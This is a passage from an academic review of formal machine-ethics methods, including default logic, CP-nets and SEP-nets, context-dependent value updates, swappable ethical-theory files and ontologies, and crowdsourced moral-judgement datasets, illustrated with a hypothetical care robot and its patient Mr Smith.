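By default, the program derives both that a murder is worse than a lie and that a lie is worse than a murder. Half of the solver's solutions recommend telling the truth and half recommend lying. If someone adds that a lie is better than a murder, the program can no longer derive that a lie is worse, and every solution that recommends the truth disappears. A person has to supply this preference because the program contains no reason for it.

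The Kantian program does not rank consequences. It assumes that everyone adopts whatever maxim the agent adopts, and it requires that there be at least one person whom others can trust. If the agent claims a right to lie, everyone has that right and nobody is trustworthy, so the agent must tell the truth even though a friend dies as a result. The program can accept that a man called Peter lies to prevent murders, because then only Peter loses people's trust.

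For Constant's view, Ganascia adds a principle that you need not tell the truth to someone who does not deserve it. In simplified form:

```
tell(X, Y, truth) :- not undeserving(Y).
tell(X, Y, lie)   :- undeserving(Y).
undeserving(Y)    :- worst_result_of_truth(Y, R), worse(R, lie).
```

Now every solution contains the lie. Ganascia points out that nobody had to state that a lie is better than denouncing a friend. However, if the default values are the same as before, murder and lying each count as worse than the other, and the preference is still there, in the last rule, which checks only whether the murder is worse than the lie.

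The Kantian program represents "tell" with a speaker and a message. Constant's version must also record the hearer, the object of the act, because his exception depends on who is listening.

The definition of "undeserving" is more doubtful. Constant presumably meant that the murderer has lost his claim to the truth because of what he intends to do. In Ganascia's rule, people lose that claim whenever the truth would lead to something worse than a lie. If poor health is worse than a lie, Mr Smith does not deserve the truth either, although he has done nothing wrong.

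Ganascia hopes that default rules will make software assistants more discreet. One assistant telephoned its owner at 3 a.m. to report that a 10 o'clock flight would be late. A designer could easily add an exception for sleeping hours, but only after thinking of it. People seem able to recognise exceptions that nobody has listed.

### When people accept cutting in line

Awad and colleagues studied this ability with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020 and kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at one of three places and read every scenario for that place: 12 at a deli, 7 at a single-occupancy bathroom or 6 at airport security. In each scenario, somebody wanted to go to the front for a particular reason, and the participant answered yes or no when asked if this was acceptable.

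Participants also rated how much better or worse off the cutter, the first, middle and last people in line, and the whole line would be in each case, on a scale from −50 to +50. They also rated how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line, and how likely the situation was. Half of the participants gave these ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards. The order made no significant difference in any scenario.

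The table gives approximate shares for nine scenarios, calculated from the appendix, which appears to list the share who said no. The appendix figures imply about 400 respondents, so they probably include people who failed the attention check.

| Place and reason | Wants the line's main service? | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Deli: a diabetic urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Deli: a customer dropped his spoon | No | 85% |
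| Deli: a customer wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| Deli: questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
| Deli: a customer wants another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Deli: a new customer wants a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Bathroom: someone is about to vomit | Yes | 86% |
| Airport: the flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Airport: the flight leaves in three hours | Yes | 19% |

Acceptability was therefore a matter of degree. If everyone had followed the rule "no cutting", the share of participants who accepted cutting would be near zero in every case. A narrower rule would forbid cutting only to people who want the main service, such as buying food at the deli. This rule doesn't match the judgements either, because most participants let the diabetic through and stopped the customer with the catering questions.

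### Preferences with everything else held equal

Awad and colleagues started from conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to represent these judgements. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes them as graphs of preferences that hold when all else is equal. For example, "If the meal is meat, I prefer red wine to white" compares two meat meals that differ only in the wine. Each variable has a table of preferences, and arrows show which other variables the table depends on.

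A CP-net can also rank what a robot does after it has lied, and *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) proposes the format for obligations of that sort. An illustrative net for Mr Smith has two variables:

```
no lie > lie
if lie:     correction > no correction
if no lie:  no correction > correction
```

The program compares outcomes by changing one variable at a time to a less preferred value. This gives a complete ranking:

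1. No lie, no correction
2. No lie, but a "correction"
3. A lie and a correction
4. A lie and no correction

The best and worst outcomes are right, but the second-best is odd, because misleading Mr Smith with a false "correction" seems worse than telling a lie and then correcting it. No CP-net with only these two variables can swap the middle outcomes and keep the same best outcome. To get from "lie and correction" to "no lie, no correction", the program must pass through one of the other two outcomes, and each step has to be an improvement. After the swap, both of those outcomes would rank below "lie and correction". The designer would need another variable, such as whether Mr Smith ends up deceived.

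CP-nets are also limited because all their variables express preferences, so they do not distinguish between a person's circumstances and the options he can rank. Awad and colleagues illustrate this with John, who is first in line when a stranger asks to go ahead of him. At an airport he always refuses, for security reasons. Elsewhere he agrees if he is on time and refuses if he is late. A CP-net can include "at the airport" as a variable with an empty preference table, so that outcomes at the airport and elsewhere are never compared, but this still treats his location as a preference variable. CP-nets also cannot represent John's estimate of how the delay would affect the people behind him.

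### Adding the scenario to the network

Awad and colleagues therefore propose the SEP-net, with separate variables for scenarios, evaluations and preferences.

| Kind of variable | In the line-cutting study | What it may depend on | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Location; reason for cutting | Nothing | From the situation |
| Evaluation | The seven ratings | Scenario and other evaluation variables | From an evaluation function |
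| Preference | Whether cutting is acceptable | Any variable | From a preference table |

The program compares two outcomes only if they belong to the same scenario and their evaluation variables have the values that the evaluation functions give. A SEP-net with no scenario or evaluation variables is an ordinary CP-net.

The design follows the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and rule-based, the other slow and deliberate. An arrow directly from the location to the verdict represents fast thinking, and a path through the evaluations represents slow thinking. This is an interpretation of the arrows, since the study did not measure how long participants took or how hard they thought.

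Awad and colleagues used significance tests to decide which arrows to draw. In each scenario, they divided the answers to each rating question into four groups, from lowest to highest, and compared the verdicts of every pair of groups. That makes 6 comparisons for each of 7 questions in 25 scenarios, or 1,050 in all. They counted a difference as real if its p-value was below 0.05. At that threshold, about one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no real difference, so chance alone could produce about 50 "effects". They report no correction for this. They also describe the test as one for paired answers, although the groups contain different people.

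Far more than 50 p-values are below the threshold, so the tests together show that ratings and verdicts are related somewhere. But they are weak evidence for any single arrow, and even weaker evidence that an arrow is absent. Awad and colleagues conclude that the cutter's own benefit did not affect the verdict, and they draw no arrow from it. Yet 17 of the 150 comparisons for that benefit have p-values below 0.05, when chance would produce seven or eight. Eight of the 17 come from two scenarios, the person who needs the toilet and the traveller with three hours to spare. For the question about everyone cutting, 62 comparisons are below 0.05. The cutter's benefit probably matters much less than the effects of a general practice, but the tests do not show that it has no effect.

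The data also don't establish the arrow from location to verdict, because the reasons for cutting in line differed between locations. Verdicts at the airport differed sharply from those at the deli and the bathroom. For example, about 80 per cent of participants would let someone cut to fetch a jacket from the bathroom, while only half would let a traveller cut after going back to the check-in counter for one. This difference may be due to the location or to the reason for cutting.

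Participants' answers to the question "what if everyone did this?" correlated most strongly with their verdicts. Awad and colleagues take this as evidence that people apply something like the tests of maxims and action plans, although participants judged how well people would fare, not whether the person cutting in line would still achieve their purpose. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already disapproves of cutting may predict worse results from it.

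People can also reach an exception by imagining what the people affected would agree to. Taking coffee from a colleague's desk breaks the rule against stealing, but it may be acceptable if the colleague would consent because they expect to need the same favour one day. Levine and colleagues (2024) call this imagined agreement a "virtual bargain". For the care robot, the question would be whether Mr Smith, asked in advance, would have agreed to be tricked into exercising.

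### One scenario through the network

In a preprint with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) built a SEP-net from the data but did not test whether it could predict people's answers. The 2024 journal version adds that test. Its simpler model, SEP-Table, handles the dropped spoon in three steps.

1. The program sets the location to "deli" and the reason to "spoon".
2. It takes one participant's ratings and finds the group that each rating belongs to. For each question, it looks up the people in the training data who rated the same scenario in the same range, and records the verdict that most of them gave.
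3. It predicts the verdict with the most votes, leaving out the question about the cutter's benefit. If the votes are tied, it chooses the more common verdict for that location.

The ranges below are from the study, but the ratings and votes are invented.

| Question | Rating | Range | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in line | −5 | Above −20, up to 0 | Acceptable |
| First person | −15 | −50 to −12 | Not acceptable |
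| Middle person | −8 | Above −18, up to −5 | Acceptable |
| Last person | −3 | Above −20, up to 0 | Acceptable |
| If everyone did this | +2 | Above −5, up to 21 | Acceptable |
| Likelihood | 70 | Above 63, up to 79 | Acceptable |

The network predicts "acceptable" by five votes to one. It never adds up the harm to the people in line. The final verdict depends on the evaluations only through a set of smaller verdicts, each based on one question.

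Awad and colleagues tested the models by training them on four fifths of the data and predicting the rest, five times. SEP-Table got 78.7 per cent of the verdicts right, the same as XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method. A second SEP-net reached 78.3 per cent, and the other three methods scored between 71.2 and 76.5. Awad and colleagues' claim that the SEP-net outperforms its competitors is therefore too strong, particularly as they left the competitors at their default settings. In a short summary, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) more carefully describe SEP-Table as matching XGBoost in accuracy. SEP-Table also trained faster, in 22 milliseconds against XGBoost's 109.

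Judging by the shares in the appendix, a program that always gave the most common answer for each scenario would be right about 72 per cent of the time. Using the ratings raises accuracy by about seven percentage points, but the program has to get them from the person whose verdict it is predicting. The arrows also came from the full data, including the parts later held back for testing.

The test does not measure the ability that prompted the study. SEP-Table stores separate votes for each of 25 reasons, so it has no votes to look up when a customer gives a new one. To handle a new reason, a designer would have to pool the votes across reasons or write an evaluation function that uses general features, such as the length of the delay.

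### The cost of choosing and comparing

Finding the best outcome is easy if the arrows in a CP-net form no loops. The program starts with the variables that depend on nothing, gives each its preferred value, and then follows the arrows to do the same for the rest. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this takes time linear in the size of the net. The same method works for a SEP-net without loops once the program has fixed the scenario and calculated the evaluations.

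Comparing two outcomes is much harder, because the program has to find a chain of single improving changes from one to the other. This is NP-hard even without loops, although some special cases are easy. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general. Their proof uses a close parallel with planning, in which each improving change corresponds to an act and the chain to a plan.

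Designers cannot always avoid loops. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, but also meat with red wine and fish with white, so each choice depends on the other. These preferences are consistent, but other loops can imply that an outcome is better than itself, and checking for this is also PSPACE-complete.

The easy task is often enough for a robot, which only needs to find the best available act. The hard task arises when the best outcome is out of reach and the robot has to choose between two others. Both tasks take little computation in the line-cutting network, because each scenario has only two possible verdicts.

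### Changing the values when the context changes

SEP-nets put the context inside the network. Dennis and colleagues instead leave the ethical reasoner as it is and change the values they give it. They specify a context with a guard, which is a logical formula that is true in that context, and an update function, which changes the ethical encoding when the guard holds. The encoding is whatever the reasoner uses to represent values, such as utilities or goals.

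In the simplest example, a smart home decides whether to switch off a light. The darkness matters in the evening but not at night, when people are asleep.

| Context | Light off | Poor visibility | Result of switching off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | +1 | −10 | People can still see | +1 |
| Evening | +1 | −10 | People cannot see | −9 |
| Night | +1 | 0 | People cannot see | +1 |

The home switches off the light during the day and at night but leaves it on in the evening. The reasoner uses the same utilitarian principle in all three cases.

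Dennis and colleagues implemented the idea in Juno, their system built around HERA. In each cycle, Juno reads its sensors, resets to a default model, applies the update for every guard that is true, and builds a new HERA model. It then performs one of the acts that HERA permits. Because each cycle starts from the default, a change of values disappears when its context ends.

Dennis and colleagues' larger example includes noisy children, a games console that keeps them quiet, and a parent who wants peace. The utilitarian version switches on the console whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian version switches it on only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children then benefit from the parent's goal. The Kantian principle can only rule acts out, so on a quiet evening it permits evacuating the house and turning on the lights without ranking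 one above the other. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the acts that the Kantian principle permits.

They also checked Juno with a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a system for a violation of some property. Here it covered every combination and sequence of contexts. The property was:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

The model checker proved, for both the utilitarian and the Kantian versions, that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. If a user later changed the values in a way that broke this guarantee, the model checker could return an example of a situation where the guarantee fails. The proof does not cover a fire that the sensors miss, and "eventually" sets no time limit.

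Exceptions to exceptions are hard to express in this method. Dennis and colleagues do not allow two contexts that can occur together to give the same consequence different utilities. Suppose the night context sets the value of being able to see to 0, and a designer wants a fire to raise it to 10. Both guards are true during a fire at night, so the designer has to change the first guard to "night and no fire". A default rule would have let the designer add the exception without changing the original. Dennis and colleagues leave conflicts between contexts to later work.

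An update can also change more than the designer intends. In an illustrative context for Mr Smith, the guard is his request that the robot use any trick it likes, and the update raises the value of his false belief from −1 to 0. HERA's principle of double effect then permits the junkyard story, because the robot no longer uses a bad means. But if the model has a single variable for false beliefs, the principle also permits the robot to falsely promise him a visit from his daughter to make him eat his vegetables. To permit deception only when it gets him to exercise, the designer would need a separate variable for each thing he might falsely believe.

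## Storing values and ethical theories apart from the facts

Juno stores its values in the same model as the facts, as a number attached to each consequence. To judge the lie to Mr Smith by someone else's priorities, a designer has to change the numbers throughout the model. The alternative is to store facts, values and theories in separate structures, so that a program can judge one situation in several ways. HERA partly separates them by applying several principles to one causal graph, and Berreby and colleagues partly separate them by modelling the good apart from the right. Other formats store a person's values, or even a whole ethical theory, as data that a user can replace.

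### Robin Hood judges Little John

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed their format for software agents that work with other agents whose ethics may differ. To judge another agent fairly, an agent may have to replace some of its own beliefs, values or principles with the other's, which requires storing beliefs, values and principles separately from one another.

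| Part | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value support | ⟨⟨act, situation⟩, value⟩ | Giving to someone you believe is poor supports generosity |
| Moral rule | ⟨situation, ⟨act, value⟩, rating⟩ | Honesty towards a liar is quite good |
| Ethical principle | A function that returns true or false for each act | Avoid any act that a moral rule forbids |
| Ethical preference | An order of the principles | Avoiding forbidden acts ranks above doing whatever a rule or desire recommends |

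A moral rule is a norm in the sense used in earlier sections. It can rate an act, such as killing a human being, or a value. A rule that rates a value covers every act that supports that value.

Cointe and colleagues demonstrate the process with Robin Hood, in a program that works in four stages:

1. It collects Robin's beliefs and desires. He believes that Paul is poor and that Prince John and Peter are rich. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich.
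2. It works out which acts would satisfy a desire and which are possible. Robin can give money away because he is not poor himself.
3. It applies his values and moral rules. Giving is generous, and Robin has a rule that generosity to the poor is moral, so giving to Paul is moral.
4. It tests every act against six principles, which Robin ranks from most to least important.

Robin's favourite principle requires an act to be possible, desired and moral, and no act is all three. Only giving to Paul satisfies his second principle, so it is the rightful act. Robbing Prince John, robbing Peter and courting Marian satisfy the third. If a designer swapped the second and third principles, these three acts would become the rightful ones, with no change to the facts or the values.

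Little John then gives money to Peter. Robin first judges him "blind", using only Robin's own beliefs, and finds the gift unethical because he believes Peter is not poor. But Little John believes Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When the program replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, Robin finds the gift ethical. The program can also replace the moral rules, the principles or everything at once, and so trace a disagreement to its source. Someone reviewing a care robot could use this to find out whether it told Mr Smith the junkyard story because it gave honesty little weight or because it believed the story.

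Blind judgement is crude, however, because Robin condemns any act he would not have chosen himself. Under the printed code, he would also judge Little John unethical for just waiting. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not represent degrees of rightfulness.

The verdicts also depend heavily on which consequences are included in the facts. In their version of the murderer at the door, the murderer also threatens to kill the host for not cooperating. The host has moral rules against lying and in favour of preventing murders. Refusing to answer comes out best because it is the only option that satisfies all three of his principles, one of which excludes anything a moral rule forbids. Refusing may get the host murdered, but the evaluation does not count that against it.

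In a later article, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier apply the process to software that trades assets according to its stakeholders' values.

### A theory in a file

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, store each ethical theory in a file of a few kilobytes, using their format Genet (short for General Ethical Theory). They argue that a machine with a single built-in theory will act against the views of everyone who holds a different one, and that storing every moral opinion of every person affected could take gigabytes. Genet files are written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag.

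Genet has three layers. The top layer defines the fields that every theory has. The middle layer fills in some of them for a base theory, such as utilitarianism, and the bottom layer fills in the rest for one person, family or business.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Base theory | For example, Kantianism |
| Agent | The person, family or business on whose behalf the machine reasons |
| Kinds of moral patient | One or more of: humans, other animals, nature, other sentient beings |
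| Influence thresholds | Two percentages, for how far drink, drugs or events such as a bereavement may affect people before their requests lose weight |
| Consequentiality | True if consequences decide what is right, false if the act does |
| Principles | One or more, each with a good-or-bad flag, a subject and a short description |

This use of "agent" is unusual because in Genet the machine itself cannot be the agent. The choice of agent can matter as much as the choice of theory. In one of Rautenbach and Keet's examples, a smart home detects a husband abusing his wife. If the agent is the family, the home may call the police, but if the agent is the husband, it may protect him.

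A principle takes one line:

```
<principle morality="false" subject="patients" specification="kill"/>
```

The line means that an act is bad if it involves killing a moral patient. It comes from the file for Christian divine command theory, which holds that an act is right if God wills it. Rautenbach and Keet explain that this commandment should also cover killing oneself, which would require the subject "all", meaning both the agent and the patients. With the line as printed, a machine would not classify its agent's suicide as bad.

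Utilitarianism has five principles, one for each level of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs: physical needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation. Egoism has the same five, with the subject changed from "all" to "agent".

Rautenbach and Keet apply four ethical theories to a version of the trolley problem in which an automatic system controls the switch for a train company, and the one person on the side track is a worker.

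| Theory | Argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Fewer people lose the life they want to keep | Divert |
| Egoism | One death harms the company's profits less than five | Divert |
| Divine command theory | Diverting the train is direct killing | Do not divert |
| Kantianism | Diverting the train uses the worker as a mere means | Do not divert |

The theories split evenly, but Rautenbach and Keet constructed these arguments themselves, and only some of the premises come from the theories' files. The Kantian file contains just two principles, described as "universallyWillable" and "mereMeans". A program that used the narrower of Lindner and Bentzen's two readings of "means" would permit diverting the train.

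Other researchers put far more of the theory into the computer. Singh had to define what it means to will a maxim and add assumptions about trust before Isabelle could prove anything about universal willing. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes the philosopher Alan Gewirth's theory in higher-order logic so that theorem provers can work on the argument itself.

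By itself, Genet supports only simple checks, such as rejecting a file that has no principles or a threshold above 100 per cent. A program would accept a utilitarian file in which consequences do not count, because the printed specification does not link those two fields. Rautenbach and Keet also provide a version for standard logical reasoners, but reaching a verdict requires a separate program to interpret the descriptions.

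Two such programs could reach different decisions from the same file. In another example, Mia, an injured alcoholic, is drunk and asks her care robot for more alcohol. In the egoist version she is 85 per cent drunk and the threshold is 30 per cent, so her request doesn't count and the robot should refuse. The Kantian file has a threshold of 50 per cent, which she also exceeds. But Rautenbach and Keet don't use that threshold in their Kantian argument. They conclude that refusing would be wrong because it would treat Mia as a means to the robot's goal of healing her. A program that applied the threshold might well refuse.

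### No exceptions

Genet's principles have no exceptions. Rautenbach and Keet consider exceptions dangerous because each one makes the next harder to resist. They ask why, if people may lie to save a life, they may not also lie to prevent great harm, lawbreaking, public humiliation or even minor harm.

The argument that accepting one exception leads to accepting the rest is weak in general. Most people in Awad and colleagues' study accepted some reasons for cutting in line but not others, and a default rule can state exactly when an exception applies. The argument has some force for a machine in somebody's home, since a user who could add exceptions freely might get it to do almost anything.

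Principles conflict more often when they have no exceptions. Rautenbach and Keet imagine an axe murderer asking a Christian where the Christian's mother is. They hold that the Christian must compromise on either the commandment against lying or the one against killing, and that a Genet-based machine would report a conflict and reach no decision. But in the trolley case they counted only direct killing. By that standard, telling the truth does not break the commandment against killing, so there is no conflict and the machine should tell the murderer where she is.

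They suggest that a later version could rank or weight the principles. This would help, but ranking the principle against killing above the one against lying would in effect create an exception, since it would permit a lie whenever one was needed to prevent a killing.

### Values as minimum standards

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, let users replace the values but not the theory. Each agent gives every value a weight, and also rates each proposition (a statement about the world) on every value. A proposition *p* is acceptable if it falls below the agent's standard on no value *v*:

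acceptable = { p : for every v, not (rating(p, v) < weight(v)) }

The more important a value is to an agent, the higher the standard. By analogy, a person who cares a lot about taste will send back bad coffee that someone who cares little would drink.

Here is Mr Smith's case in this format, with invented numbers:

| | Honesty | Health |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's standard | 2 | 2 |
| Mr Smith has a false belief | 1 | Unrated |
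| Mr Smith is healthy | Unrated | 3 |

The false belief fails the honesty standard, so the robot may not do anything that causes it, however much his health would improve. If the designer lowers the standard for honesty to 1, the robot may lie. An unrated proposition always passes, so forgetting to rate a consequence has the same effect as approving it.

Wyner and colleagues wrote a planner in Prolog that leaves out any act that would make an unacceptable proposition true. In their example, the planner finds two acceptable plans, and it still finds only those two after they add an act that reaches the goal but also brings about something unacceptable.

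One of those two plans leaves an unacceptable fact in place, because the basic method only stops the agent from introducing new ones. If the robot deceived Mr Smith yesterday, it has no duty to correct his belief today. In a stricter version, an act that relies on an unacceptable fact must also remove it. The robot could then lead an exercise session that depended on the false belief only if the same act corrected the belief. But it could still leave him deceived while doing anything that did not depend on the belief.

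From these weights and ratings, the program infers which plans an agent's values allow. Wyner and colleagues also suggest that two agents could cooperate on plans whose outcomes both find acceptable, even if for different reasons. However, the method always evaluates plans by their consequences, and it accepts any plan whose consequences are good enough, even if another plan would have better ones.

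*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) instead records whether the transition from one state to the next promotes or demotes a value. A designer could therefore mark the lie as demoting honesty even if Mr Smith did not believe it. In Wyner and colleagues' format, a lie that nobody believes has no unacceptable consequence unless the designer adds one, such as "the robot has lied". They criticise a related system for not representing when a value has reached a satisfactory level, since one beer can promote happiness but eight lead to a hangover.

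### One theory to break the other's ties

IDP is a knowledge base system, which stores information once and uses it for several kinds of reasoning. An IDP specification has three main parts. The vocabulary lists the types and relations, the theory (in the logical sense of a set of formulas) contains the rules, and the structure contains the facts of one case. Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, describe three tasks IDP can perform: checking whether a complete description obeys the rules, filling in the missing parts of an incomplete one, and finding everything that meets a condition. A robot can therefore use the same files to work out what it ought to do, and a designer can use them to query one possible outcome.

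One approach uses IDP to combine deontology with utilitarianism. One theory ranks the possible outcomes, and the other breaks ties. In one example, a robot has to give an elderly woman her medicine just as a fire alarm sounds, though there is no sign of fire. Each choice has two possible outcomes.

| Choice | Rank by duty | Utility of the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Give her the medicine | Highest | 2 and 1 |
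| Call the fire brigade | Middle | 3 and 2 |
| Do something unrelated | Lowest | 0 and 0 |

One choice is better than another if each of its outcomes is at least as good as each of the other's, and at least one is strictly better. If duty comes first, the robot should give her the medicine.

The result is less obvious if utility comes first. By utility alone, calling the fire brigade is better, since its worst outcome has the same utility, 2, as the best outcome of giving the medicine. Duty breaks that tie in favour of the medicine, so one outcome of giving the medicine is now better than one outcome of calling the fire brigade. Neither choice is then better overall, so adding the tie-breaker removes the clear preference that utility alone gave.

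Baniasadi and colleagues say it would be easy to change the best choice to calling the fire brigade. Under their definitions, this would take more than reversing the priority of the theories.

### Ontologies of ethics

An ontology can hold facts, values and theories as separate groups of classes. *ApplE* is written in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, and has one module for ethical theory and another for the context of an event. A reasoner can infer class membership from the ontology. For example, anything that belongs to bioethics also belongs to applied ethics, and therefore to ethics.

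It can infer less about right and wrong from the classes alone. One axiom requires every morally right act to uphold at least one ethical principle:

MorallyRightAction ⊑ ∃upholdsPrinciple.EthicalPrinciple

The sign ⊑ means that everything on the left is also on the right, but not necessarily the reverse. A right act must therefore uphold a principle, but an act that upholds one is not automatically right. Likewise, a wrong act must violate at least one principle. The lie to Mr Smith violates transparency and arguably upholds a principle of doing good, so it meets the conditions for both right and wrong acts. *ApplE* therefore adds if-then rules, written in a language called SWRL, that sort acts into right, wrong and grey.

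*A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (DeBellis, 2018) uses the same two languages to encode more than 40 moral choices and several moral systems. In one case, a society can maximise wealth or minimise inequality.

| | Maximise wealth | Minimise inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of 95 per cent of people | −1 | 4 |
| Well-being of the other 5 per cent | 100 | 4 |
| Average | 4.05 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 22.01 | 0 |

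The utilitarian rule maximises wealth by choosing the option with the higher average. The fairness rule minimises inequality by choosing the option with the lower standard deviation, which measures how widely well-being varies. Both rules use the same facts, so it is easy to see why their verdicts differ.

The fairness rule would accept any loss of well-being to make everyone equal, since the standard deviation is also 0 when everyone is equally miserable. Both rules select any option that beats at least one alternative. With three options, the second-best beats the worst, so each rule would select two options, although DeBellis allows only one decision for each choice.

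A third project uses SUMO, a general-purpose ontology, to define ethical theories. Ecosyste.ms' *Formalization of Ethical Theory* describes it as initial work on precise definitions of deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism within one framework. Formal Ethics Seed Ontology's *Formalization of Ethical Theory* adds that the definitions are written in SUO-KIF, SUMO's logical language. Such definitions would give a reasoner more information than Genet's short descriptions, but a reasoner applying utilitarianism would still need to get the utilities from another source.

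Work on values tends to leave out ethical theories. *ApplE* cites COVER, the Common Ontology of Value and Risk, which includes agents, events and context but does not link these theories to the context of an act.

### Changing the theory under Mr Smith's record

Suppose a designer has described Mr Smith's case for a utilitarian machine. The act is "motivates Mr Smith", and the consequences are a false belief and good health. A user then loads Genet's file for divine command theory, which has a principle against lying. A program that looks for an act called "lie" finds none and reports no violation. The designer can relabel the act, but then the supposedly neutral facts contain a category chosen to suit the new theory. For Kantianism, the record would also have to include the robot's goals, and for double effect, which consequence led to which. Theories are therefore interchangeable only if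 the record contains everything each one requires.

A designer can also trim the theory to fit the record, as Rautenbach and Keet did. They describe divine command theory as concerned with intentions, but they limit Genet to judging acts because including intentions and desires would complicate it too much. They therefore leave out the last of the Ten Commandments, which forbids a desire. They also reduce the first four to a single principle against blasphemy, although one of the four is about keeping the Sabbath. A Christian who chose this file would get a machine that followed only part of the theory.

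The true-or-false flag for consequences excludes theories that combine consequences with other considerations. Ross's list contains a duty to do good, which depends on consequences, and a duty to keep promises, which does not. Kim and colleagues test an action plan for both generalizability and utility, and Baniasadi and colleagues combine duty and utility. *ApplE* describes consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics as having no members in common, which would also rule out mixtures, but its printed axiom only prevents something from belonging to all three, so a mixture of two would be allowed.

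Rautenbach and Keet attach the flag to the whole theory because they assume that all its principles are the same kind. Giving each principle its own flag would make that assumption unnecessary. The file would then need an order of priority, like the one Robin Hood has, to settle conflicts between the two kinds of principle.

Users also have to know which theory to choose. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024) presents three questionnaire programs for identifying a user's theory, based on psychological scales, scenarios about values, and thought experiments. Twenty people tested the programs, which were acceptably easy to use, but none classified people accurately. The groups had only three to nine members, too few to detect anything but extremely strong correlations, so this result is weak evidence on its own. But larger psychological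 studies also suggest that most people do not rely on a single moral theory. Seakgwa replies that a machine with a choice of theories might still match its users' judgements more often than a machine with only one, though nobody had yet tested this.

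## Judgements in ordinary language and in trained models

The principles in a Genet file are short labels such as "mereMeans", which a program cannot apply until somebody defines them. Around 2020, researchers in natural language processing began filling the fields of a record with plain English sentences and training neural networks to interpret them. A text field can describe any act that a person can put into words, including acts the designer did not anticipate, but it lacks the fixed rules of inference that come with a logical formula.

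### Three collections of everyday judgements

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 "rules of thumb" in *Social Chemistry 101*, each stating a judgement of an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." They started with 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read a situation and wrote one to five rules it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave.

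One of the situations is "Punching a friend who stole from me". It has four rules.

| Rule of thumb | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person | The narrator |
| It is OK to want to take revenge | The narrator |
| People should not steal from others | The friend |
| It is bad to betray a friend | The friend |

The rules do not give an overall verdict on the punch. The two about the narrator support different judgements, and the format has no field for recording which matters more.

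Workers then broke each rule into parts. "It's good to care for the elderly" becomes the judgement "it's good" and the action "caring for the elderly". Each breakdown has 12 attributes, and these are the main ones:

| Attribute | Belongs to | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rule | Morality, social norm, advice, or "it is what it is" |
| Moral foundations | Rule | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity, each paired with its opposite |
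| Expected agreement | Rule and action, separately | Five bands, from almost no one to over 90 per cent of people |
| Social judgement | Action | Five grades, from very bad to very good |
| Cultural pressure | Action | Five grades, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |
| Legality | Action | Legal, tolerated or illegal |
| Agency | Action | Something a person does, or something that happens to them |
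| Taking the action | Action | Five grades, from explicitly not happening to explicitly happening |

The second row comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory on which moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns.

The social judgement field records what the writer of the rule meant, even if the worker filling it in disagrees. A separate field records the worker's guess at how many people would agree, so the collection can store an unpopular opinion and mark it as unpopular. But when Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules, women and people in cities tended to guess higher. The 137 workers who took part were also a narrow group, as 89 per cent were white and almost all had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

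Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, gave some of these rules to crowd workers as prompts for short stories. They collected about 14,000 and kept 12,000 after a check. Every story has seven sentences, one for each field. Here is one of them, slightly shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | You shouldn't cause pain and discomfort to other people |
| Situation | John, a police interrogator, is questioning a suspect in a terror plot |
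| Intention | John wants information from the suspect |
| Moral action | John treats the suspect with respect and goes on asking questions |
| Moral consequence | The suspect refuses to speak |
| Immoral action | John has the suspect waterboarded until he gives up some information |
| Immoral consequence | The suspect agrees to talk, but John can't tell whether the information is reliable |

This is close to the pair of records that Mr Smith's case needs, because it contains the agent's intention, two options and the consequences of each. It has no field for how good or bad the consequences are. "Moral" and "immoral" mean only that an action follows or breaks the norm in the top row, and the writer decides what breaks it. In another story, the norm is to respect others at work, and the "immoral" action is eating a strong-smelling curry in an open-plan office.

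Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to tell the moral actions from the immoral ones, and varied which fields it received. Of their three test sets, one contained unfamiliar norms, one avoided words typical of either kind of action, and one contained pairs of actions with very similar wording.

| Text the model received | Accuracy across the three test sets |
|---|---|
| The action | 79–84% |
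| The action and the norm | 87–92% |
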